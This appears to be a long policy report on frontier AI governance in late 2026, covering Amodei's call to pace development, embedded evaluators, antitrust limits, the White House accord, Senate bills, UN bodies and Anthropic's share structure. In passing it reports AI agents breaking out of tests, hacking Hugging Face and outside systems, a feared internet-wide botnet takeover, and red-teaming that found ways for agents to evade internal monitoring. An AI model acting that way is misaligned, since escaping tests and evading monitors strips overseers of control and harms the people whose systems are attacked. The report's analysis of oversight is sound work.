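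By early September, some of Anthropic's own researchers were warning about the dangers of AI. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and said the companies were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger stayed at Anthropic, where he leads a team that stress-tests the company's safety methods. He put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10% and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

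In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing the rate at which companies improve their models. One was recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build more capable AI, which then speeds up the work further. He wrote that this had made progress drastically faster since roughly the summer, and that it could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results.

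His other reason was the Hugging Face incident. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a similar group of more capable agents could take over the internet through a lasting network of hijacked computers. He put the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars, and expected the scale to grow after that. He does not derive this forecast from data. The threat of lawsuits might still deter a large company from risking damage on that scale, but it would do much less to prevent the bigger disasters he expects to become possible later.

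Amodei had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control. He compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways researchers can examine, so he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. Companies would keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had.

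He proposed three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives a team of outsiders ongoing access like an employee's. Anthropic committed to this at once, and Amodei asked governments to require it of the others.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress.
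3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify them.

The first step is the only one that a company can take alone. It could show each company whether its rivals were slowing down, though it does not oblige anyone to do so. That evidence might be enough in a stag hunt, but in a prisoner's dilemma the companies would also have to face a penalty, which evaluators cannot impose.

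### Embedded evaluators

Anthropic already published hundreds of pages about its models and their risks, but Amodei conceded that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Brittney Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). An evaluator inside the company can look for what the reports omit.

The idea grew out of shorter visits. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. The assessment covered one month, ending on 16 March. OpenAI's engineers saw the first signs of trouble in May, so even a perfect assessment in March could not have detected it. This is a strong argument for having evaluators stay at the companies.

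In October, Anthropic gave six METR researchers company laptops, office space and internal tools. Sizov (2026) reports in the Ukrainian article *Anthropic Lets Independent Researchers Look Under the Hood* that their access roughly matches that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams, and that the company encourages staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. METR will publish its own findings on the company's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require METR to remove information in a few categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and details of how Anthropic builds its models. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

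Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they examine or depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and in October it was in early talks with Hugging Face.

On the day Amodei's essay was published, Altman promised that OpenAI would take the same step. Ten days later, OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors. The principles give the company time to fix problems before assessors publish them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). A delay is sensible for a security flaw that attackers could exploit, but harder to justify when assessors find that a company broke its own rules.

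In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Transluce is a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave, and Goodfire analyses their internal workings. OpenAI's terms differ considerably from Anthropic's.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Team and time** | Six people, with no announced end date | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
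| **Access** | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk teams | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A few models, including at least one internal one, and selected tests |
| **Limits on publication** | Removal of information in a few fixed categories | Removal of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Removal of non-public information, and no results on internal-only models |
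| **Right to comment on removals** | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for further access. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing, equipment and workspace. Transluce's unredacted report goes to the Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release. This is a strength because the committee would otherwise rely heavily on what OpenAI's managers tell it.

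In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the pilot falls short of Altman's promise. OpenAI presented the pilot as meeting a different pledge, the White House accord that companies signed in September. Researchers interviewed for NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also thought the pilot fell far short.

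Under one of its conditions, Apollo cannot publish what it learns in conversations with OpenAI's staff unless the company formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal. A rule like this protects against gossip and misunderstandings. But OpenAI had fired three safety researchers a month earlier, in a dispute partly about how staff communicated with METR, so employees may already hesitate to tell evaluators things that aren't in the documents.

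Evaluators can achieve something even without formal powers. A researcher from METR and another from Redwood Research spent three weeks testing the system that OpenAI used to monitor its internal agents. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, published in October, reported several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring. When the test began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and error. The two researchers found this gap, which transparency laws had not revealed, and OpenAI now monitors every such run for its most capable models.

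### Why competition law stands in the way

Amodei acknowledges that some of the coordination in his second step is "legally challenging" and would need government support. The main obstacle in the United States is the Sherman Act of 1890, which forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. A company may delay a model on its own, but two rivals that agree to delay their models are agreeing to offer customers less than competition would have, as a cartel does. A company in a criminal cartel risks a fine of $100 million or more, its executives risk up to ten years in prison, and injured customers can sue for three times their losses.

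Concern for safety is a weak legal defence for an agreement between competitors to limit competition. An American engineering society barred its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that cheap bids would lead to unsafe buildings. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court struck down the rule and held that competitors cannot defend such a restraint by arguing that competition is harmful. AI companies that agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous would be making much the same argument.

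There are good reasons for this strictness. In 1969 the US government accused the country's largest carmakers of conspiring to hold back equipment that reduced pollution, and they settled the case that year. Their alleged agreement slowed down a safety technology and left the public breathing dirtier air.

The companies therefore want the government to exempt some safety agreements. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request "a ruse". The suspicion is reasonable, because a sincere agreement and a cartel can look alike from outside. In the earlier two-company example, each firm is $10 billion better off if both hold back than if both race. An agreement would raise their profits whether they made it out of fear of disaster or to avoid competing.

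Companies do not need an antitrust exemption for every kind of cooperation. They can jointly ask lawmakers to limit the pace of development, and they can obey a limit that the government imposes. They can also usually share safety findings, as long as they do not use the talks to settle prices or release dates. A private agreement on pace is riskier. If officials set the limit, published their reasons and gave it an expiry date, the companies would have less room to turn it to their advantage. But that requires a government willing to act, and a private agreement could start sooner.

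### How rivals responded

Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the AI developer xAI, wrote that "Dario is right". Hassabis agreed with the direction but thought the details needed work. Rosenbacke and colleagues also cite Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, as favoring better engineering inside the companies instead of a slowdown. Nvidia sells chips to most of the companies in the race, so a slower race could reduce its sales.

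In mid-September, Microsoft's AI division released draft rules for how its models should behave and gave the public six weeks to comment, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues. Under the draft, a model must never resist correction or shutdown, expand its task without permission, adopt goals that nobody gave it, or hide its reasoning from human auditors. These rules are useful, but they do not determine who may order a shutdown.

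The leaders' statements made it harder for any of them to argue that the danger was imaginary, but did not commit anyone to a particular pace of development. Altman promised evaluators, and neither Musk nor Hassabis set a limit that an outsider could check. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, Amodei thought that the perceived need to stay ahead of China would limit how far democracies could slow down, and that the stronger kinds of global agreement were unlikely.

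### "Who Can Say No?"

In October, Rosenbacke and colleagues proposed three questions that every AI company should answer in public:

- Who inside the organisation can stop a system, and who answers for approving it?
- Who outside checks the decision, and what can they do if they disagree?
- What happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it?

An adequate answer must include a named person, a date and a number that someone else can measure. It must also include a power to stop, which somebody must have used or tested, and a company that has never stopped anything should say so.

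Alongside the questions, they propose three measures. First, a named person would be responsible for each important decision, and a record would show who objected beforehand and what happened to the objection. Second, an outside supervisor could block a short list of actions, such as starting a training run above a compute threshold or letting agents operate outside a closed test environment. Third, each company would publish how long it took to build a new model and how long an independent team took to check it.

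Rosenbacke and colleagues use the term "review debt" for the backlog that builds up when a company finishes new models before reviews of earlier ones are complete. Suppose a company finishes a model every three months and an independent review takes four. Even with enough reviewers to start on each model immediately, the company will finish the next model a month before it gets the verdict. If AI then speeds up development to one model a month, the company will have finished four more models by the time it gets the verdict on the first. Rosenbacke and colleagues want companies to commit in advance to the checks they must finish before taking the next step. They stress that a gap between development time and review time is only a warning sign, because the speed of a review doesn't show how good it is.

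They object that under the existing plans, independent evaluators "can look and warn, but not stop". They point out that the banking comparison omits what makes bank supervision effective. A bank does not choose whether to pay its supervisor, and the supervisor can move from questions to warnings to orders, and finally freeze a product or block a dividend. Even these powers may not be enough. Switzerland's regulator had broad powers over Credit Suisse and had worried about it for years, but never used the strongest ones before the bank collapsed in 2023.

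The criticism is accurate for METR, Apollo and Transluce, but not for all outsiders. The European Commission can order a company to withdraw a model from the European market. OpenAI's safety committee can also halt a release, though it belongs to OpenAI's own nonprofit parent. It is unclear whether either power applies to a training run in progress, which is when the agents misbehaved in May.

Rosenbacke and colleagues would start with publication, which a company can do alone, then move to a contract that gives the supervisor the power to stop training and release, and finally to a law. They concede that a company facing an expensive stop could leave the contract or move the work elsewhere, so they want this power to take effect only once enough companies have signed. Three of the four authors work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they have an interest in seeing more decisions reviewed.

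### Should the industry set its own pace?

Dave Karpf (2026) raised a more basic objection in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, published five days after Amodei's essay. He accepts that Amodei is sincere and that commercial pressure makes AI more dangerous. But he thinks a company cannot be trusted to restrain its own industry, because it will revise its proposals whenever they get in its way. He observes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing.

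Karpf argues that bank supervisors are effective only because the law requires them and threatens heavy fines. Without that legal backing, he expects embedded evaluators to resemble Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the energy company Enron's books before its collapse. He also asks who would pay them. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. Karpf argues that an evaluator doing similar work for a fifth of that salary will eventually apply for one of those jobs, and may not want to offend a future employer.

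Matching those salaries for six evaluators, at $400,000 each, would cost $2.4 million a year, which a fund paid for by all the companies could easily afford. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose such a fund, run by an independent body, and a waiting period before evaluators can join a company they examined. But a fund that pays in cash could not match the shares that have made many AI employees rich.

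Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, points to non-financial ties, quoting METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that METR shares a building with some of them. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR, that it has too few staff, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. METR deserves credit for disclosing the ties. Such ties are hard to avoid while so few people know how to test a frontier model, which is a reason to train more evaluators outside the industry.

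Amodei asked for more than self-regulation, which is the best reply to Karpf. His June plan would let the government block a release, and his September essay calls on governments to make embedded evaluators compulsory. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists these evaluators among the principles for legislation in Amodei's follow-up. In the meantime, no federal supervisor with the power to impose fines existed as an alternative to METR's six researchers. American bank supervision also began privately. Before the United States had a central bank, New York's banks examined one another through a shared clearing house, which could expel those that failed. Supervision later became a legal requirement.

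That reply justifies starting with volunteers, but it does not show that they would keep cooperating in a serious dispute. The clearing house could punish a member by expelling it. If METR concluded that Anthropic should stop a training run and Anthropic disagreed, METR could publish its reasons, with some details removed, and Anthropic could continue the run.

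## September to November 2026: what governments and the United Nations did

On 12 September 2026, Amodei called on governments to make embedded evaluators compulsory. On 29 September, President Donald Trump told AI companies to police themselves, and he and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House. The same day, a Republican senator blocked a bill that would have put a federal board in charge of safety standards.

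### The White House accord

The signed accord is titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Free Press Journal's *President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (2026). Trump published the same document as "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence".

Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) point out in *AISN #83* that "super intelligence" here just means AI. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes an executive order, signed that day, that replaces the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", so official American usage now applies the term even to ordinary chatbots. The accord applies to companies that train and deploy frontier models, whether or not those models surpass the best humans at anything.

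The text takes up one page, plus a page of signatures. It asks each company to set up four layers of control.

| Layer | Task | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| **1. Controls** | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and stop them from hacking other systems | The company's operating teams |
| **2. Internal check** | Make sure the controls work and that the company fixes any problems | A separate internal team |
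| **3. External check** | Assess independently whether the controls work | An outside auditor or evaluator |
| **4. Oversight** | Receive reports from everyone above and make sure the company fixes any problems | An independent committee of the company's board |

The first layer lists cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats. It covers training as well as release, which matters because OpenAI's agents broke out during internal training and tests. The accord also calls for a board committee, which the 2023 White House commitments did not.

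The accord is weaker than the Seoul commitments of 2024 in another respect, because none of its four layers requires a company to name a level of risk at which it would stop. An auditor could therefore report a serious failure and the company could still release the model.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. A voluntary accord cannot exempt them from competition law, so agreeing on a slower pace at those meetings would still be a legal risk.

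### Who audits, and what follows a breach

Under the third layer, a company must "partner with" an independent auditor or evaluator. In practice the company chooses which one, and no public body has to approve the choice. The results go to a committee of the company's directors, and the accord gives neither the government nor the public a right to see them.

The committee's power depends on the company. OpenAI already had a Safety and Security Committee that can halt a release, under its settlement with two attorneys general. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes, so he can replace any director on such a committee.

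Under the accord, auditors also check only whether controls are "operating as intended", not whether they are good enough. Suppose a company designs a monitor to catch 95% of its agents' attempts to leave a test environment, and the agents make 10,000 attempts. An auditor who confirms the 95% rate can report that the control works, even though the monitor missed 500 attempts. A good auditor would mention the 500, but the accord does not set a minimum catch rate.

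The agreement also sets no penalty for a breach. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports that the White House announced no enforcement mechanism and that Trump called the agreement "morally binding". Trump listed the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could catch bad actors. Duball notes that Trump left out the Federal Trade Commission, which can treat a broken public promise as deception and was already investigating two of the six signatories, Anthropic and OpenAI.

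Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", and Zuckerberg used the same words. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, described it as the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), from the libertarian Cato Institute, called it "in many ways a positive step" but said it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

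During the signing, evidence about self-policing came from The New York Times, which reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The newspaper had seen company emails in which executives called for faster testing. If the report is right, OpenAI's staff noticed a problem but lacked the power to make anyone fix it. The fourth layer could help by letting warnings reach directors without passing through the chief executive, but only if those directors were willing to overrule him.

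### The bill that Ted Cruz blocked

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, wanted the federal government to set the standards. His bill was the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) describes its main provisions:

- An AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department would set enforceable technical standards and security controls.
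- Frontier developers would give the board access to each new model at least 45 days before release.
- They would have to put safety plans in place.
- They would report safety and security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if an incident posed an imminent threat to national security.

Forty-five days is longer than METR's first month-long assessment of four companies' internal models, but much shorter than the four months Apollo Research has at OpenAI. The ordinary reporting deadline is 30 days, compared with 15 in California. The access rule applies only when a company plans to release a model, so a model kept for the company's own research could escape early review. The bill might have prevented an incident like the Hugging Face hack, which involved an unreleased model, depending on the security standards the board wrote.

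Warner asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that fails if a single senator objects. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate's commerce committee, objected. The outcome is therefore weak evidence of how many senators supported the bill. Another Republican senator, Josh Hawley, argued in The Washington Post that day for mandatory testing before release.

Cruz objected that the bill would give the board and the Commerce Department too much authority, and he wanted a role for "independent judges". He said that a federal law must also deal with the growing patchwork of state laws, and that Congress should not legislate "hastily or in a closed manner". He described AI as an economic and ideological race with China.

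His worry about concentrated authority deserves a serious answer, because the Commerce Department works for the president. A president could use a safety board to delay companies he disliked and approve those he favoured. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon makes this concern more than theoretical. The Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* reports that Pete Hegseth, the war secretary, labelled the company a "supply chain risk" after it resisted demands to loosen safeguards on military use of its models, and several lawsuits followed.

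Congress could reduce that danger and still have a regulator by giving board members fixed terms, requiring them to publish the reasons for their decisions and letting companies appeal quickly to a court. Brian Schatz, a Democrat from Hawaii who co-sponsored the bill, saw more danger in having no regulator. He asked whether companies "rolling toward the biggest IPOs in human history" would restrain themselves if doing so hurt their share price.

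Cruz said he was working with the Republican leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar on a different bill about catastrophic risk. Two weeks earlier, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) had reported that Senate negotiators wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. Their draft would also override state AI laws.

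Neither California nor New York can block a release, so a federal power to do so would protect the public better than either state's law if officials used it. An administration that prefers self-policing might well not use it, and the country would then have given up its state laws for an unused power. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and more than a dozen other groups, including Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies, had urged senators on 16 September to avoid this trade. They wanted binding standards set by the government and compulsory independent audits, with states free to add stricter rules.

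Neither bill was close to passing. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported on the morning of the White House meeting that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bipartisan bill before the November elections. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026) gives no new date for a vote, and Warner did not expect Congress to return until after the elections.

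### The case for voluntary rules

When reporters asked Trump why they should trust technology leaders to regulate themselves, he answered, "Because they're outstanding people." He also argued that frontier models are very complex and hard for an outsider to "get into". Vice President JD Vance also preferred working with the companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

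Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, said technological progress had "rendered obsolete" the ideas in an earlier report by the House's own task force on AI. He would not commit to any legislation. Dean Ball had similarly argued that definitions of frontier models can quickly become outdated. A voluntary accord is easier to rewrite than a statute, and this one took effect immediately, while the Senate was still arguing. The accord leaves open the option of a law, stating that it may eventually "make sense to codify these steps".

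Trump's point about complexity is harder to reconcile with what he signed, because the third layer depends on outsiders who can access the models and judge the controls. If METR's staff can do that for Anthropic, a government can hire people with the same skills or pay METR to do it. The speed of change is a better reason to give an agency flexible powers, as New York did, than to have no binding rules.

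The administration's other main argument is that stricter rules might slow American companies, and a Chinese company could take the lead. This is like the two-company race described earlier, but between countries. However, outside audits and incident reports take much less time than a pause, so the argument is weaker against Warner's bill than against a limit on training.

Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that the risks would fall only with strong legal liability, regulation and a change in the AI race. Plaintiffs in a San Francisco class action have begun to test liability. They allege that OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face broke a computer-fraud law, and argue that the agents' autonomy is no defence.

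### The government's own testers

In the United States, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests frontier models. giga.law's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House* reports that the three companies agreed to share early versions of their models so that the centre could assess their capabilities and security before release. No federal law required the companies to do this.

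In August, the government and the leading companies agreed on a wider voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models but did not publish the rules. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller AI companies were unhappy about this. A start-up cannot prepare for a review whose rules it has not seen, while the large companies helped negotiate the framework. Secrecy can be justified for test questions, since a developer could train a model to pass them, but it is harder to justify for the rules on who must submit a model and what happens afterwards.

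On 4 October, Trump announced another body, a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Vance and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, are also members, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). An intelligence chief has access to classified information about foreign AI projects, but his agencies publish little of what they learn.

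Britain's AI Security Institute, which the government set up in 2023 under another name, does similar work with more money. By 2025 it was advertising funding of £66 million a year, whereas Congress had set aside up to $10 million for the American body in 2024. Neither has had the legal power to demand a model or stop a release. The American body has more informal influence because its government is a large customer. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed agreements with the Pentagon, and a company that wants such contracts has a reason to cooperate. The same relationship could make officials reluctant to publish findings that embarrass an important supplier.

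### The UN's panel and dialogue

Most people who would suffer in an AI disaster live outside both countries. The United Nations is the obvious place for their governments to be heard. In August 2025, its General Assembly created two bodies through resolution 79/325.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer. The Secretary-General proposes the members and the General Assembly appoints them. The panel assesses existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects, and produces a yearly report. The report must be relevant to policy but "non-prescriptive", so it can describe a danger but can't tell governments what to do about it.

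People usually compare the AI panel with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), but governments approve the summary of each major IPCC report line by line. Although this makes the text cautious, it also makes the findings hard for governments to dispute afterwards. Without this step, the AI panel's scientists can write more freely and quickly, but governments can ignore them more easily.

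The United States, home to all six signatories of the White House accord, voted against approving the members of the panel, the world's main scientific body on the subject. The Associated Press reported in February 2026 that the General Assembly approved them by 117 votes to 2, with Paraguay casting the other vote against.

In September the panel published its brief on what OpenAI's agents had done that summer. The brief was useful because it gave every government the same account, including those without their own experts. But the panel has no power to enter a company, question its staff or test an unreleased model, so it can analyse an incident only after someone has disclosed it.

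The second body is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting of governments, companies, researchers and campaigners. The resolution scheduled the first session for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. Participants compare experience and discuss where countries might cooperate, but they cannot pass binding rules. The General Assembly also limited both bodies to non-military AI, so neither covers the military uses that rival governments fear most.

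### Washington and Beijing

The United States and China, whose companies lead the field, have discussed AI directly. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to ‘super intelligence’ dialogue amid AI tensions*. Trump and Xi Jinping talked about AI again in Shenzhen in November. Much of what is known about those talks comes from one side's remarks.

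| Subject | Who described it | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| **Dialogue and incident channel** (September) | The United States | An announcement that both will exist |
| **"Joint guardrails"** (November) | Trump | A spoken claim that the leaders agreed some were needed, with no details |
| **AI "always under human control"** (November) | China | A principle in China's account of the talks |
| **Humans involved in military decisions made with AI** (November) | Bessent | A spoken claim, absent from every written statement released after the talks |

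Catherine Thorbecke reports the first two November items in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), and Voice of America reported the last in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). The missing text matters because the two sides could later disagree about what they promised, such as whether a person has to approve each target or only switch the system on. Negotiating a sentence would have forced them to choose, or at least shown that they could not. They had managed to do so before, when the White House's written summary of a November 2024 meeting between Joe Biden and Xi recorded that both leaders wanted people, not AI, to control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

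The incident channel may be the most practical step. If an American company's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese bank, officials in Beijing would have to decide within hours whether this was an accident or an attack. A prompt message from Washington, with technical details that the bank could check, might prevent retaliation. The two countries would not need to trust each other much, because both would lose if they fought over an accident.

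The US government can only pass on what it knows, though, and OpenAI was slow to understand what its agents had done. No general federal law requires AI companies to report such incidents. Warner's 72-hour reporting rule would have given the government information to send through the channel. Without a rule like it, the Chinese government might learn about an American accident from a Chinese bank rather than from Washington.

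The channel also does nothing to verify restraint. Neither government has agreed to limit training, count chips or admit inspectors. In a stag hunt, talks like these could help by persuading each side that the other is worried too. But if either government still believes it would gain by racing, it can keep racing while taking part in the talks.

### What other countries can influence

Britain plans to seek a compact on AI in 2027, when it leads the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China. The G20 works by consensus and cannot enforce what its leaders sign, so any compact could go only as far as those two countries allow. It could still be worthwhile if it produced modest written commitments, such as a shared definition of a reportable incident, which the two countries have not published.

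Other countries have more direct leverage over the companies. They can keep a model off their markets, as the European Commission already can. This protects their own citizens from a faulty product but does less to prevent a disaster that crosses borders. In the earlier example, a company gains $50 billion by releasing a model early, and the 1% chance of disaster gives it an expected loss of $10 billion. If countries that account for a fifth of the gain shut the model out, the company still comes out $30 billion ahead. They would need to account for more than four-fifths of the gain before the company could expect to lose money by releasing early. Banning all of the company's products would hurt it much more, but would also cut off the hospitals and businesses that rely on them.

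Countries that host key suppliers have a stronger position. The Dutch government decides which of ASML's advanced chip-making machines may go to China, and TSMC's most important factories are in Taiwan. Together, the Netherlands and Taiwan could slow every frontier company at once. But both are unusually exposed to American pressure, because ASML's machines contain American technology, which gives the United States a say in where they go, and Taiwan relies on the United States for its defence.

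Countries that host data centres can set conditions, such as a right to inspect, in return for land and electricity, although a company may then build in a place with fewer conditions. Countries with neither chips nor large markets can still train their own evaluators, send them to institutes like Britain's, and require companies to report any incident that affects systems on their territory.

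## October and November 2026: Anthropic's stock market listing and who votes at each company

Governments had left most safety decisions to the companies, so those decisions depended heavily on who controlled each company. In autumn 2026 Anthropic rewrote its rules on who controls it as it prepared to sell shares to the public.

It filed a prospectus, the document that describes a company to investors, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) on 26 October. Trading began on 19 November. A day later Anthropic (2026) announced that the offering had closed, at 1.127 billion shares for $83 each, or about $93.5 billion. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, reports that seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought another $26 billion of stock privately. Reuters had put the expected value of the whole company at $1.5 trillion, in KSL's *Who controls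 powerful AI?*

### Five classes of shares

Anthropic has five classes of shares, according to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Companies with unequal voting rights usually have two or three.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | The public and the founders, among others | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
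| **E** | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |
| **F** | A company owned by the seven co-founders, which holds the only share | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| **N** | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| **T** | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), which holds the only share | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | No |

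Shareholders decide most matters by general vote, including the election of the three directors whom the trust does not choose. The founders hold 50.1% of that vote, and issuing more stock does not dilute their share. If every Class A holder voted against them, the founders would still win by 50.1% to 49.9%. According to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Anthropic warns buyers of Class A shares that their votes will usually make no difference to the result.

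Each co-founder also owns about 240 million Class A shares, which gives the seven of them roughly a tenth of the company. They have all pledged to give away 80% of their equity, but a founder could give away 98% and still have a say over the Class F share. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei also votes the shares of two charities, so donating shares does not always mean giving up their votes.

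The founders vote the Class F share as a group, so four of the seven can direct it. If no majority of them agrees, its votes follow the split among Class A holders. If only three founders were left, two of them could control the share. It disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic and Google 13.4%, by Zinner's figures. Both hold Class N shares, which carry no vote on directors or other general matters. Delaware law still gives each class of shares a separate vote on charter changes that would harm its rights. If Amazon sold its shares to an unrelated buyer, they would generally become Class A shares, but all Class A holders together have only 49.9% of the vote. In 2024 critics worried that Amazon and Google might one day outvote the trust. The new structure largely removes that concern but raises another about the founders.

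### Replacing the chief executive

The board decides who runs Anthropic. Because the trust elects four of the seven directors, those four could dismiss Dario Amodei even if every founder objected. If they refused, the trustees could remove them and elect others. (One of the four seats carries an additional approval requirement.)

The trust's majority on the board is thin, however. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, lists the directors in early October, when one of the trust's four seats was empty. The trust had elected three of the six sitting directors. The others were Dario Amodei, the chief executive; his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president; and a director chosen by investors. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive broke ties. If the board had split three to three over Dario Amodei's own job, he might have had the casting vote,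 unless rules on conflicts of interest had stopped him from using it.

The trustees answer mostly to each other. They appoint new trustees by majority vote, for one-year terms that they can renew without limit. In late October there were four:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, who chairs the trust and runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative
- Richard Fontaine, head of the Center for a New American Security
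- Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist

Before appointing anyone to the board, the trustees must notify its nominating and governance committee. Nasdaq normally requires this committee to be independent of management, but Anthropic is exempt because the trust controls most of the board. Anthropic has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee. She therefore learns in advance who may join the board that supervises her and her brother, though the notice does not give her a veto.

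### Delaying a profitable model

Anthropic's share structure would make it easy for managers to delay a model that customers are waiting for if they wanted three more months to test it. Shareholders cannot order a release or vote out the directors who support the delay.

The reverse case, in which managers want to release the model and the trustees think it is too dangerous, is harder. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that Anthropic tells investors the trust has no authority over daily management or strategy. The trustees would have to persuade the four directors they elect, who could then outvote the other three and order the managers to wait.

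It is less clear that the managers would have to ask the board at all. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Tech Policy Press that he did not think he had seen an explicit rule requiring managers to defer to the board on a risky release (Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*). The board has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug maker Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The trust had elected both. OpenAI's safety committee has written authority to halt a release.

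A company can release a model in an afternoon, while trustees who had to replace a director reluctant to stop the release would first need to learn of the problem, agree among themselves and recruit someone. Their power is more useful for choosing cautious directors in advance than for stopping a particular model.

### Changing the trust

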